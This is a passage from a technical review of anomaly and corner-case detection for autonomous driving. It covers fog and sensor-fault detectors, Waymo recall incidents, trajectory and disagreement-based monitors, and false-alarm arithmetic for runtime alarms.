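Some anomaly scores improved and others got worse. With camera images, the AUROC of the largest logit rose from 46% to 75% for LCPS, while entropy performed slightly worse. For Mask4Former3D, all five scores had a lower AUROC and AP. Its best mean open-IoU rose from 9.6% to 11.3%, but the outlier IoU fell from 0.32% to 0.21%, so the gain came from recognizing known objects rather than detecting unknown ones.

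Yan and colleagues conclude that features that help a network classify known objects do not necessarily help it distinguish unknown objects from them. For example, a network can use colour to become more confident that an object is a car without learning what else might have that colour. They also suggest that camera features make a network more sensitive to changes between training and test scenes.

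The test made only limited use of cameras, however. Both combined networks received only the front image, because the shared training data provide one front view per scan. Points beside and behind the car had no matching image, although *DriveOSS* contains images from all six cameras. Each network also processed one scan at a time, so neither could use the additional points that the LiDAR records on an object as the car approaches it.

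## Weather, new places and sensor faults

Dense fog, an unfamiliar country or a dirty lens can change the whole image. Methods for detecting unknown objects score individual pixels, points or boxes, but a detector for these changes needs only one score per frame. Schmidt and colleagues, who call such changes covariate corner cases in their data-based definition, built and tested a detector of this kind.

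### One score per image

The detector uses the encoder of a segmentation network, the part that turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. If $z_{ij}$ is the vector at row $i$ and column $j$ of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the detector first averages over the grid:

$$\bar z = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} z_{ij}$$

It does this for every training image and stores the averages. The nearest-neighbour version computes the anomaly score as the squared distance from a new image's average to the 50th nearest stored average. The other version fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, to the stored averages and treats a low density as a sign of unfamiliarity. Both versions use a threshold to turn the score into an alarm, and neither needs example outliers.

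Averaging works well for detecting changes that affect the whole image. A distant shopping cart that alters 0.1% of the grid barely changes the average, so detecting it still requires anomaly segmentation.

Schmidt and colleagues also tested a simpler score, the average uncertainty of all pixels. They took the uncertainties from two networks designed to find unknown objects, the convolutional network U3HS and Prior2Former, which outputs masks as Mask2Former does. For each of the $K$ classes, these networks output a number $\kappa_k$ that works like an amount of evidence, and a pixel's uncertainty is

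$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_k \kappa_k}.$$

With 19 classes, a total of 19 gives an uncertainty of 1, and a total of 190 gives 0.1.

### Cityscapes against five other datasets

The networks were trained on Cityscapes, and the detectors had to separate Cityscapes images from those of five other datasets. ACDC contains photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Unfamiliar images | Gaussian mixture | 50th neighbour | Average uncertainty, U3HS | Average uncertainty, Prior2Former |
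|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 99.9 | 99.9 | 29.5 | 44.9 |
| Indian Driving Dataset | 99.8 | 99.8 | 9.5 | 70.2 |
| A2D2, German roads | 99.9 | 99.9 | 37.0 | 18.5 |
| Cityscapes with synthetic rain | 99.1 | 98.9 | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| Cityscapes with synthetic fog | 84.5 | 85.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 |

Average uncertainty did worse than chance in seven of ten tests. Schmidt and colleagues say this is because averaging discards where in the image the uncertainty lies, and because both networks produce uncertainties that are meant for small unknown objects and are poorly calibrated for changes to the whole scene.

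These reasons better explain results near 50% than results far below it, which occur only when unfamiliar images tend to have lower average uncertainty than familiar ones. One possible cause is a difference in how many pixels lie on borders between objects. Suppose 10% of the pixels in a busy city image lie on borders and have an uncertainty of 0.5, while the rest have 0.02, giving an average of 0.068. On a snowy country road, border pixels might have 0.6 and the rest 0.03, but if borders cover only 4% of the image, the average is 0.053. The country road image then seems more familiar, even though both kinds of pixel are more uncertain than in the city image.

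Reversing the U3HS score would raise its result on Indian roads from 9.5% to 90.5%, but the same change would worsen Prior2Former's result on those images. Developers cannot know in advance which direction will be right for a new place.

### Fog from light to dense

Schmidt and colleagues also tested the Gaussian mixture detector on three densities of synthetic fog separately, and the average of those results matches the 84.5% for synthetic fog. In the standard model of fog, a share $e^{-\beta d}$ of an object's light reaches a camera $d$ metres away, so a larger $\beta$ means denser fog.

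| $\beta$ | Light arriving from 50 m away | AUROC | FPR95 | Mean IoU, Prior2Former | Mean IoU, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 78% | 67.8% | 84.3% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 87.2% | 44.8% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| 0.02 | 37% | 98.5% | 7.0% | 68.5% | 51.9% |

Dense fog was easy to detect and lowered both networks' mean IoU by about seven points compared with light fog, which was hard to detect but had little effect on segmentation. Schmidt and colleagues consider this pattern appropriate because an image with a thin haze still resembles the training images. They report correlations with absolute values above 90% between detection and segmentation accuracy, but each is based on only three fog densities. Mean IoU may also understate the danger, since fog hides distant objects first and a distant pedestrian covers few pixels.

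### Lost cargo in fog

A car may encounter fog and an unknown object at the same time. To test this case, Schmidt and colleagues created Foggy Lost and Found by adding the same synthetic fog to Lost and Found, the dataset of small obstacles on the road. They used U3HS and Prior2Former to find the obstacles and the Gaussian mixture to detect the fog.

| $\beta$ | U3HS: AP / FPR95 | Prior2Former: AP / FPR95 | Fog detection: AUROC |
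|---|---|---|---|
| no fog | 55.8% / 26.1% | 66.6% / 16.8% | – |
| 0.005 | 51.7% / 45.4% | 67.6% / 16.0% | 60.5% |
| 0.01 | 49.6% / 43.8% | 68.2% / 15.3% | 70.3% |
| 0.02 | 50.1% / 40.8% | 69.6% / 17.6% | 88.2% |

The same fog can be a serious problem for one network but not for another. It raised U3HS's false-alarm rate by almost 20 percentage points, while Prior2Former's hardly changed and its AP improved slightly.

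The increase for U3HS occurred in the lightest fog, which the Gaussian mixture detected little better than chance. Light fog barely reduced accuracy on known classes, but it impaired this network's detection of unknown objects, and a whole-frame alarm would often have missed the fog. FPR95 also uses a new threshold for each fog density. A car would keep one threshold, so part of the deterioration could appear as missed obstacles instead of false alarms.

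### Weather or camera?

The near-perfect scores on ACDC do not prove that the detector recognises bad weather. According to *ACDC* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, its images were recorded in Switzerland with a GoPro camera, which was mounted behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow. Cityscapes was recorded mostly in Germany with a different camera. A detector could therefore separate the two datasets by colour, sharpness or reflections from the glass, without responding to weather.

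A2D2 makes this explanation more plausible. Schmidt and colleagues include it as a change of domain, but *CROWD* (2026), a paper on dashcam recordings, lists A2D2's recording locations as Gaimersheim, Ingolstadt and Munich. A2D2 therefore shows the same country as most of Cityscapes, recorded with different equipment, and the AUROC is still 99.9%.

The two synthetic datasets have the two lowest scores. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that the rain images were slightly harder to detect because they came from a different camera, but Huang and colleagues describe both datasets as original Cityscapes images with rain or fog added, so the camera is the same. The 99.1% score for rain is therefore evidence that the detector can also respond to something other than a change of camera, although it may be reacting to traces of the artificial rain.

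### Foundation models as input monitors

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, controlled for the camera by counting clear-weather ACDC images as familiar. Their monitor takes its features from a vision foundation model, a large general-purpose model, instead of the car's perception network, so it can be used even when that network's internals are inaccessible. The best version overall used the image encoder of Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, and modelled the features with a normalising flow.

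With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images, this monitor accepted 2% to 8% of the ACDC images from fog, snow and darkness as familiar, but 35% of those from rain. CLIP features lowered the rain figure to 22%. Synthetic rain with drops on the lens was much easier to detect, and Grounding DINO detected every such image. Even this test does not completely isolate the effect of weather, because the ACDC camera was in front of the windscreen in clear conditions and behind it in rain.

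Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, also separated normal from adverse images within ACDC. Their method starts with known normal images and an unlabelled mixture, and gradually sorts the mixture by nearest neighbours. With DINOv2 features, it reached an AUROC of 82.8%. The method differs too much from Schmidt and colleagues' for a direct comparison, but the result also suggests that the task is harder when the normal and adverse images come from the same dataset.

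Results depend heavily on the choice of foundation model. In dense synthetic fog, Keser and colleagues' monitor accepted none of the images when it used Grounding DINO features, but 70% when it used features from one version of DINOv2. The energy score of an ordinary segmentation network had an AUROC of 49% on the same fog, which is no better than guessing.

Keser and colleagues also used their monitor to separate Lost and Found images from Cityscapes images, with an AUROC of 95%. They count this as detecting new objects, but the obstacles in Lost and Found are mostly tiny. Its streets and car parks also differ from those in Cityscapes, so the monitor may have responded partly to the different locations.

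### Unfamiliar and harmful

Guérin and colleagues stress that unfamiliar images do not always cause errors. For example, *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) presents SIFR, a network that combines two frozen foundation models and trains on street scenes only from Cityscapes. On ACDC, SIFR reaches a mean IoU of 83.7% in fog, 75.3% in snow and 57.9% at night. RobustNet, a 2021 network in the same comparison, reaches 64.3% in fog and 24.3% at night.

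Schmidt and colleagues' detector gives nearly all of these photographs a higher anomaly score than Cityscapes images. For SIFR, most alarms in fog would be unnecessary and alarms at night would be justified, but the alarm alone does not distinguish the two cases.

Familiarity partly predicts errors. Keser and colleagues tested a Cityscapes-trained segmentation network on the Indian Driving Dataset and removed the least familiar images. Mean IoU was 43.6% on all images, 46.9% on the more familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. The network was still inaccurate on that quarter, and a car could hardly drive safely while ignoring the other three quarters of its frames.

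*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) uses a foundation model to predict errors directly. Its monitor compares features from an object detector with features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. It learns from labelled images to make the two sets of features similar when the detector finds every person and different when it misses one. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of people found in accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. In images with rain, snow or fog, the share was 71.4%, compared with 65% to 68% for methods that look for unfamiliar inputs. The images were general photographs rather than road recordings, and the monitor needs labels for the failures it predicts.

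### Sensor faults

Sensor faults are covariate shifts too, and some start outside the camera. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions blurred images, a worn mounting that lets a sensor vibrate, and a program that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes shutter or diaphragm failures and heat that impairs autofocus.

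Schmidt and colleagues simulated two faults on Cityscapes images, using white boxes of 20 sizes and random noise of 50 strengths. Detection improved steadily as the faults grew. The boxes covered between 0.7% and 11.9% of the image. The detector always found boxes above this range but did not reliably find those below it, so the team excluded the smaller ones. In a full-size Cityscapes image, 0.7% is a square about 120 pixels wide, so a few dead pixels would go unnoticed, as expected from a score that averages over the image. Schmidt and colleagues did not test how much these faults harmed segmentation.

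A detector of unfamiliar images also cannot tell a fault from fog. The sensor monitor in *VALISENS* (2025), a cooperative driving project, instead classifies conditions it was trained to name, including dirt, ice, fogging and defects of the image sensor. Its dataset combines recordings from reliability tests, public driving data and physically produced faults. The classifier passes the type of fault to the part of the system that merges sensor data, which could then rely less on the affected camera. As the camera's condition worsened in two steps, an object detector's mean average precision (AP averaged over classes) fell from 65% to 54% and then to 28%. However, the classifier cannot name a fault missing from its training data.

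### Leaving the training distribution and leaving the ODD

Whole-frame detectors compare an image with the training data, whereas the operational design domain (ODD) is a set of conditions that developers declare. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which includes limits on the surroundings, the region, the time of day, and the traffic or type of road.

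If the ODD permits light fog but all training images show clear weather, a car in light fog is outside the training distribution but inside its ODD. Hodge and colleagues give a similar example of a rare traffic sign that belongs to the ODD but appears in too few training images for the network to learn it.

The reverse happens when a system approved only for traffic jams uses a network trained on all kinds of motorway traffic. Once the jam clears and the cars speed up, the system is outside its ODD, but the images still resemble the training data. An image-based OOD detector should therefore not raise an alarm, and the speedometer would be a better monitor.

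*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* confirms that the ODD and the training data do not always have the same boundaries, so a car needs to check whether it is within each. It can easily compare its speed, the time and its position with the ODD's declared limits, but it needs perception to detect conditions such as worn lane markings or heavy rain.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether vision-language models could recognise such conditions without special training. They collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, including road markings, signs and types of weather. GPT-4o found 40% of the conditions when given a plain list of all their names. It found 73% when given separate instructions for five groups, with reasoning steps for each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with the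 same instructions. Both models are now outdated, so current ones may do better. Ünal and colleagues considered 73% too low for a car to rely on, since a missed condition could let the system operate where it should not. They considered it useful for checking a route in advance, with a person reviewing the results.

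## Unusual situations made of familiar objects

When a car drives the wrong way in good light, only the combination of its direction and its lane is unusual. Detectors of unknown objects or bad weather are likely to miss it, because a segmentation network labels its pixels "car" with high confidence and the average features of the image resemble those of any other street.

Suppose almost all training images show the lane ahead and 40% show the front of a car, nearly always in the oncoming lane. A moving car that faces the camera in the lane ahead might still appear in only one image in 100,000. An anomaly score can detect it only by modelling the car front and the lane together. Even then, a single image may not be enough to distinguish it from a car parked facing the wrong way, but the next second of video would show whether the car is moving.

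The child behind the van is still harder to detect, because the image does not show the child. *Integrating End-to-End and Modular Driving Approaches for Online Corner Case Detection* (Kaljavesi, Su and Diermeyer, 2024) describes detection at the scenario level as much more complex than at the lower levels, because it depends on patterns over time.

### Closed lanes and hand signals

Robotaxis have met such scenes on public roads. In July 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six events in Phoenix in April in which a car did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into a planned construction zone. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between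 the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction.

Signs and cones are common on freeways, and their meaning depends on how they are arranged. A row of cones across a lane closes the whole lane, including the gaps between them, while a single cone on the shoulder closes nothing. According to the filing, the May events may have occurred because the driving system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A better detector could help a car recognise the zone, but it wouldn't correct a wrong ranking of hazards.

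By 29 June, Waymo had installed new software on all its driverless vehicles to improve recognition and priorities, but the problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide, and a new recall covered 4,488 vehicles.

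Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. If the car lost sight of the officer, the images from that moment may have shown an ordinary intersection, though a system with a memory could have kept the instruction from earlier frames.

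The meaning of a situation can also depend on how familiar objects move. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes the rolling roadblock, in which a police car with its lights on zigzags slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. A Waymo car tried to overtake one, and Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan argues that driving is a social behaviour as well as a set of rules, and that drivers who have never seen a rolling roadblock still work out that they should stay behind it.

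NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall of Waymo cars that could stop for a school bus, then set off again before it had switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. A network can label the bus correctly in every frame without giving the planner the state of the lights and arm, which it needs. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had failed to fix the problem. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the update.

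### Predicting the next video frame

Bolte and colleagues define a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that the system cannot predict, and they built a detector to match that definition. They adapted its main idea from video surveillance, where a network learns what normally happens and a program flags frames that differ from the network's prediction. Most of the picture from a fixed surveillance camera stays still, but the whole picture from a moving car changes constantly, so the network also has to predict the effects of the car's motion.

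The detector takes video from a single front camera. One network uses the preceding frames to predict the current one, and the error $e_i$ is the difference between the predicted and the actual brightness of pixel $i$. A segmentation network labels the same frame. The detector keeps the errors on the eight Cityscapes classes that can move and sets all others to zero. It then adds up the squared errors, giving more weight to pixels near the bottom of the image, which usually show closer objects:

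$$\epsilon' = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{relevant}} e_i^2\left(1-\frac{h_i}{H-1}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the pixel's row, counted from the bottom, and $H$ is the number of rows (256). An error of 20 on a pedestrian's foot in row 50 contributes 400 × 0.80, or about 322. The same error on a distant car in row 150 contributes 165, and on a tree it contributes nothing.

The last step rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in a set of frames:

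$$\epsilon = \frac{\epsilon'-\min \epsilon'}{\max \epsilon'-\min \epsilon'}$$

In a moving car, this set may consist of all frames so far, so the score depends on the history of the drive. If earlier values ranged from 100 to 1,100, a frame with a value of 600 scores 0.5. After one extreme event with a value of 10,100, the same frame would score only 0.05 and might fall below a fixed detection threshold. Bolte and colleagues also allow the range to come from validation data, which would avoid this problem.

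They used only the three demonstration videos that come with Cityscapes for the prediction network, training on two and testing on the third in every combination. An autoencoder adapted for prediction had a mean squared error of 210, compared with 319 for PredNet, an existing video-prediction network. Errors were highest in finely patterned parts of the image, so the team blurred both the predicted and the real frame before comparing them.

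The evidence is a score curve for one of these videos, with three marked peaks. The highest occurs when a woman suddenly crosses the street in a bend, which is a convincing corner case. Another occurs when the car ahead turns right and the recording car moves slightly left to pass it, and the third occurs when an oncoming car comes close. The last two are fairly ordinary traffic, so they might count as false alarms. Bolte and colleagues could not measure error rates because they knew of no driving dataset with labelled corner cases.

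The score would probably jump in the same way when the child ran out from behind the van, but not before. It might stay low for a wrong-way car that approaches steadily. The cones around a closed lane would add nothing to the score because they don't belong to any of the eight classes.

### World models

A frame predictor is a small example of a world model, a network that learns how scenes normally develop. Bolte and colleagues point out that such a model can equate "new" with "abnormal" only if its training data represent normality well enough. Otherwise it also flags harmless situations missing from the data. A model trained only on dry roads, for instance, might flag the spray behind every truck.

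A model that outputs a single future also does poorly when several futures are plausible. If a car at a junction is equally likely to turn left or right, a network trained to minimise the average squared error tends to predict a blurred mixture of both, which is wrong whichever way the car turns. Bolte and colleagues reduced the blur with a second network that learns to distinguish predicted images from real ones, but their predictor still outputs only one future.

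A world model can instead assign a probability $p$ to each possible future and use $-\ln p$ as the anomaly score. Either turn, with a probability of 0.5, then scores 0.69, while a manoeuvre with a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9. This separates uncertainty about ordinary traffic from surprise, provided the probabilities are accurate for rare events, for which the model has the fewest examples.

### Paths that traffic rarely takes

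A trajectory model works with the positions of road users over time and leaves out image details that do not matter for the movement of traffic, such as shadows and leaves. Driving systems already predict the paths of other road users, as Bolte and colleagues note, so much of the input is available. In their review of edge-case detection, Rahmani and colleagues separate trajectory-related cases, which concern motion prediction, planning and control, from perception-related ones. They found that earlier surveys had concentrated on perception.

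The general recipe comes from anomaly detection and applies to anything that moves. Developers train a model on recorded paths, and the model estimates how probable each new position $x_t$ is, given the earlier positions and a map $m$. The anomaly score adds up the surprise over $T$ steps:

$$s = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}, m)$$

The model can recognise the wrong-way car only because the map gives the permitted direction of each lane. If one in 100,000 recorded cars drove against the direction of its lane, the first clear movement in the wrong direction adds $\ln 100{,}000$, or about 11.5, to the score.

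The following steps add little to the sum, because a car that has driven the wrong way for a second will probably continue. Dividing the sum by the number of steps would make long and short paths comparable, but it would also hide the event. Over 50 steps, the 11.5 shrinks to 0.23 per step. A detector has to use either the undivided sum or the largest single surprise.

A zigzagging police car should also get a high score, because vehicles rarely cross all lanes back and forth. But the score only measures how rare the movement is, so it can't show that the officer wants everyone to stay behind. A driver reversing into a parking space would also get a high score, although that is harmless. Conversely, if most drivers in the recordings exceed the speed limit, speeding gets a low score even though it is a violation.

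Input errors can also look like anomalies. When a tracking program confuses two cars that pass each other, it may record one of them jumping three metres sideways. An outdated map could make every driver in a temporarily redirected lane appear to be driving the wrong way. Cones do not move, so the model has no path to score when a closed lane has no traffic. It also has no path to score for a child who has not yet appeared.

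### Disagreement between two driving systems

Comparing two systems avoids the need to define what is normal. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) pairs a primary system with a secondary one trained for the same task and requests human supervision when their outputs differ by more than a threshold. It uses only these outputs, so it works even when the manufacturer keeps the primary system's internals secret.

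The first demonstration used ordinary photographs. Two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, chose different classes for 23.3% of the ImageNet validation images. If a person checked these images and corrected the errors, ResNet-50's error rate would fall from 25.2% to 10.7%, compared with 19.3% if the person checked the same number of randomly chosen images. The remaining 10.7% are images for which both networks gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers could not reveal the error.

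In the driving experiment, the primary system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot. The secondary system was a network that output a steering angle based on camera images and changes in the video over up to one second. Its training data came from 420 hours of automated driving by 16 Teslas. The recordings contained 6,500 disengagements, in which either the driver or Autopilot ended automated steering. Disagreement between the two systems predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators had labelled as challenging. A small computer in a Tesla Model S also compared the systems in real time, and a display notified the driver when they disagreed.

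The 90.4% is a recall, so interpreting it also requires the number of alarms on uneventful stretches. Lowering the threshold would raise both. The two driving systems may have been less independent than the two classifiers, because the network learned from periods when Autopilot was steering and could have picked up some of Autopilot's tendencies, including bad ones. Comparing steering angles also cannot show that a car should brake, since two systems that steer straight past the parked van give the same angle even if both are going too fast.

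Kaljavesi and colleagues compare speed as well as steering, and combine two kinds of driving software. A modular system has separate programs for steps such as perception and planning, which makes its behaviour easier to trace. An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into a driving path and can use details that the modules discard. In their research car, the modular system drives, while the end-to-end network runs alongside and can influence only the speed. They trained the network first in the CARLA simulator, to imitate a rule-based driver with privileged information about the simulated world, and then on real recordings of a human driver.

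To compare steering, the detector measures the sideways positions $a_i$ and $b_i$ of the two planned paths at $n$ points and adds the largest difference to the average one:

$$L = \max_i |a_i-b_i| + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |a_i-b_i|$$

The team gave both parts equal weight because it lacked the data to choose better weights. If the paths differ by 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 metres at five points, $L$ is 1.5 + 0.8, or 2.3 metres.

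When the car passed a parked vehicle, the modular system correctly moved out to overtake, but the end-to-end network kept trying to stay in the middle of the lane. Kaljavesi and colleagues acknowledge that this disagreement could cause a false alarm. Disagreement means either that at least one system is wrong or that both have found acceptable solutions, and comparing them doesn't show which.

For speed, the network sorts each situation into one of four classes, from 3 (no immediate danger) to 0 (immediate braking). The detector raises an alarm when the class drops and the modular system does not lower its target speed at the same time. Taken literally, this rule also raises an alarm when a pedestrian walks in front of a stationary car, because the car's target speed cannot fall further. It raises no alarm if the class stays at 0 while the modular system accelerates, because the class has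 not dropped.

Kaljavesi and colleagues tested the method on a private track with moderate traffic, where other road users deliberately provoked corner cases on a stretch missing from the training data. They conclude that an end-to-end network can contribute to corner-case detection. Their evaluation was qualitative, so it gives examples of the method's behaviour but no rates of missed cases or false alarms.

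Turns can distort measurements of a monitor's performance. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines monitors that estimate when a driving planner called VAD will depart from an expert's path. Heading differences of more than 10° between the planner and the expert are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the driving command alone, which tells the planner where to go, predicted them with an AUROC of 79.5%.

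Suppose 70% of large heading errors occur in turns, but only 11% of moments without such errors do. A monitor that outputs 1 in every turn and 0 elsewhere then has an AUROC of (1 + 0.70 − 0.11)/2, or 79.5%, although it cannot distinguish turns with large errors from other turns. Anyone testing a disagreement detector should first compare it with this kind of trivial monitor.

### Two people with different views

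*A-Eye* uses human drivers to find dangerous perception errors. Two people in a driving simulator control the same car in CARLA. One drives while seeing only the output of a segmentation network, which colours each area by class, such as road, car or pedestrian. The other sees the normal image and takes over when the situation becomes dangerous. Each intervention marks a possible corner case, and the program saves the three seconds before it.

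The team stopped the network's training early so that it would make more errors, and interventions then occurred every 3.34 km on average. After collecting 50 cases involving pedestrians, they replaced ordinary training frames with the 1,500 saved frames. For a fair comparison, they also built a training set with about as many pedestrian pixels but no corner cases. The table shows the IoU for pedestrians, averaged over five runs.

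| Training data | 21 critical test scenes | 21 ordinary test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% | 49.4% |
| More pedestrians | 54.0% | 55.9% |
| Corner cases | 56.8% | 53.8% |

Most of the gain in critical scenes came from training the network on more pedestrians of any kind. The corner cases added less than three points, and in ordinary scenes the corner-case network scored two points lower than the one trained on extra pedestrians. In a second round of driving, the corner-case network averaged 13.8 km between interventions, compared with 7.7 km for the original. These averages come from only 11 and 13 interventions with the same two drivers, so chance could explain much of the difference.

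The set-up was made for driving, but it gathers training data and cannot run in a car on the road. It also finds only situations in which the network's output misleads a human. If the network labels a wrong-way car correctly, both drivers see the car and probably react the same way, so the set-up misses the situation. It also misses the child behind the van, because neither driver can see the child.

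A simulator can also take the place of the second driver. The detector in *A machine learning environment for evaluating autonomous driving software* (2020) compares a driving system's estimates, such as the position of an object, with the true state of the simulated world, and saves every mismatch beyond a set tolerance for later analysis. The example system also estimates how cautiously the car needs to drive. Since a simulator has a record of the child behind the van, developers could use this comparison to find scenes in which the system was not cautious enough.

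### Rules and language models

On a real road, a car has to rely on general knowledge to be cautious near the van. Rahmani and colleagues call methods that rely mainly on expert insight "knowledge-driven" and consider them largely overlooked. Experts can write a rule before any car has encountered the situation. To account for the child, a program could calculate which part of the pavement the van hides and check whether a person there could reach the lane before the car has passed.

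Such a rule covers the hidden child without an anomaly score, but because it would apply to nearly every parked van, it works better as a permanent limit on speed than as an alarm. Rules also cover only the situations their authors anticipated. For example, a rule that closes a lane behind a row of cones might fail when the wind has knocked over every second cone.

Language models offer a way to use general knowledge without writing every rule by hand, although they were not made for driving. A vision-language model can take a camera image and a question about the scene as input. A text-only model needs a description from the car's perception system, such as "police car ahead, lights flashing, moving from lane to lane". If the perception system misses the cones closing a lane, the description omits them, and the language model cannot infer that the lane is closed.

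The judge should flag different scenes depending on how the question is worded. A good model should flag only a harmless carnival float behind a barrier when asked whether a scene is odd, and only the van when asked whether a scene could become dangerous. The question about danger is better for detecting the hidden child, but the answer would also be "yes" for many ordinary streets, so developers would still need a scale and a threshold.

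Ünal and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o give only a rough idea of the accuracy to expect, because recognising a road sign is a different task from working out what an officer wants. A suitable test would need sequences in which the same objects mean different things, such as cones stacked on a maintenance truck and cones across a lane. It would also have to count false alarms on ordinary drives.

Delay limits which models can be used. Kaljavesi and colleagues argue that a secondary system need not run as fast as the driving system, and suggest the reaction time of a human safety driver, about 1.2 seconds, as a guide. At 100 km/h, a car covers 33 metres in that time. That delay may be acceptable for a row of cones visible from 200 metres away, but it is too long for a child who steps out 15 metres ahead.

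A car can receive information about some situations before it reaches them. Besides changing its software, Waymo changed its operations after the spring incidents to better identify construction zones planned in advance, according to NHTSA. A car that has a closure on its map does not have to infer it from the cones. A rolling roadblock starts without notice, so the car has to interpret it as it happens.

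## From alarm to safe response

A detector can help a moving car only if a high anomaly score leads to a suitable response in time. Developers therefore need a fixed threshold, a time limit, a rule for combining successive frames and a planned response.

### Responses and time limits

A car can respond to an alarm by slowing down, stopping, handing control to a person in the driver's seat or asking a remote operator for help. It can also switch to different software. Houben and colleagues suggest that an OOD detector could switch between one network specialised in city streets and another in motorways. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a car that can switch from neural networks to a perception program that doesn't use AI. The car's anomaly monitor also starts recording sensor data, which developers can use to retrain the networks.

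The right response depends on the scene. A car should brake for or steer around a shopping cart in its lane, slow down in dense fog, and ignore a statue behind a fence, but the anomaly score may be equally high in all three cases. Every response also has risks. A car that stops on a motorway because of unusual light may cause a rear-end collision. A handover to the driver requires the driver to be attentive, and a backup program helps only if it handles the scene better than the networks do.

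The time limit follows from the braking distance, which is $v^2/(2a)$ for a car with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$. At 100 km/h and 6 m/s², this is 64 metres. If the detector first recognises a mattress at 80 metres, the car has 16 metres left before it must brake, which it covers in under 0.6 seconds. Image processing, confirmation over several frames and the build-up of brake pressure all have to fit into that time. Confirmation over five consecutive frames at 10 frames a second would take 0.4 seconds from the first frame.

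### How many alarms are real

Papers usually report false-alarm rates per pixel or LiDAR point. A car needs one decision per frame, so developers must choose a rule for combining the flagged pixels or points, such as a minimum size for the flagged area. Suppose the resulting detector wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary frames and catches 95% of frames with a real anomaly. At 10 frames a second, it processes 36,000 frames an hour and raises 36 false alarms. If one frame in 100,000 contains a real anomaly, there are 0.36 such frames an hour, and the detector catches 0.34 of them, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. The false-alarm rate would have to be about a hundred times lower for half of the alarms to be real.

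Requiring several flagged frames in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors in successive frames were independent. With independent errors, three ordinary frames in a row would all trigger the detector with a probability of 0.001³, or one in a billion. But the camera image changes little in a tenth of a second, so a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably look like one in the next. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 90% probability that a false alarm continues into the next frame. The detector still flags 0.1% of ordinary frames, but in runs that last ten frames on average.

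| Frames required in a row | Delay after the first flagged frame | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms if errors persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 36 an hour | 3.6 an hour |
| 2 | 0.1 s | one in 28 hours | 3.2 an hour |
| 3 | 0.2 s | one in 28,000 hours | 2.9 an hour |

If errors persist from frame to frame, the rule would have to require about 45 frames in a row, or more than four seconds, to reduce false alarms to one in 28 hours. If each real anomaly is visible for three seconds, one anomalous frame in 100,000 means one anomaly every 83 hours. A car that waits for three frames would have about 240 false alarms for each real anomaly. Misses persist too, since a grey sofa that blends into the asphalt in one frame will probably do so in the next.

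*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a rule of this kind on a monitor that checks whether a driving model's written reasoning matches its planned path. The model makes a new plan about every 100 milliseconds, so a bad plan may be replaced before the car has carried out much of it. The rule combines five verdicts over 0.4 seconds and gives recent ones more weight. It raises an alarm if the current and previous plans are both inconsistent, or if the current plan is consistent but the three before it were not. The test had 92 cases, 25 of them inconsistent, far too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and no car acted on the alarms.

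False alarms take up staff time when a whole fleet reports to one centre. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) calls the number of false alarms a centre can process its false-alarm budget. The framework detected 52.9% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 23.4% at a rate of 1%. The paper concludes that the framework remains functional within a strict budget. This conclusion is reasonable for collecting interesting recordings, but a car that relied on the framework for braking would miss more than three quarters of anomalies at the 1% rate.

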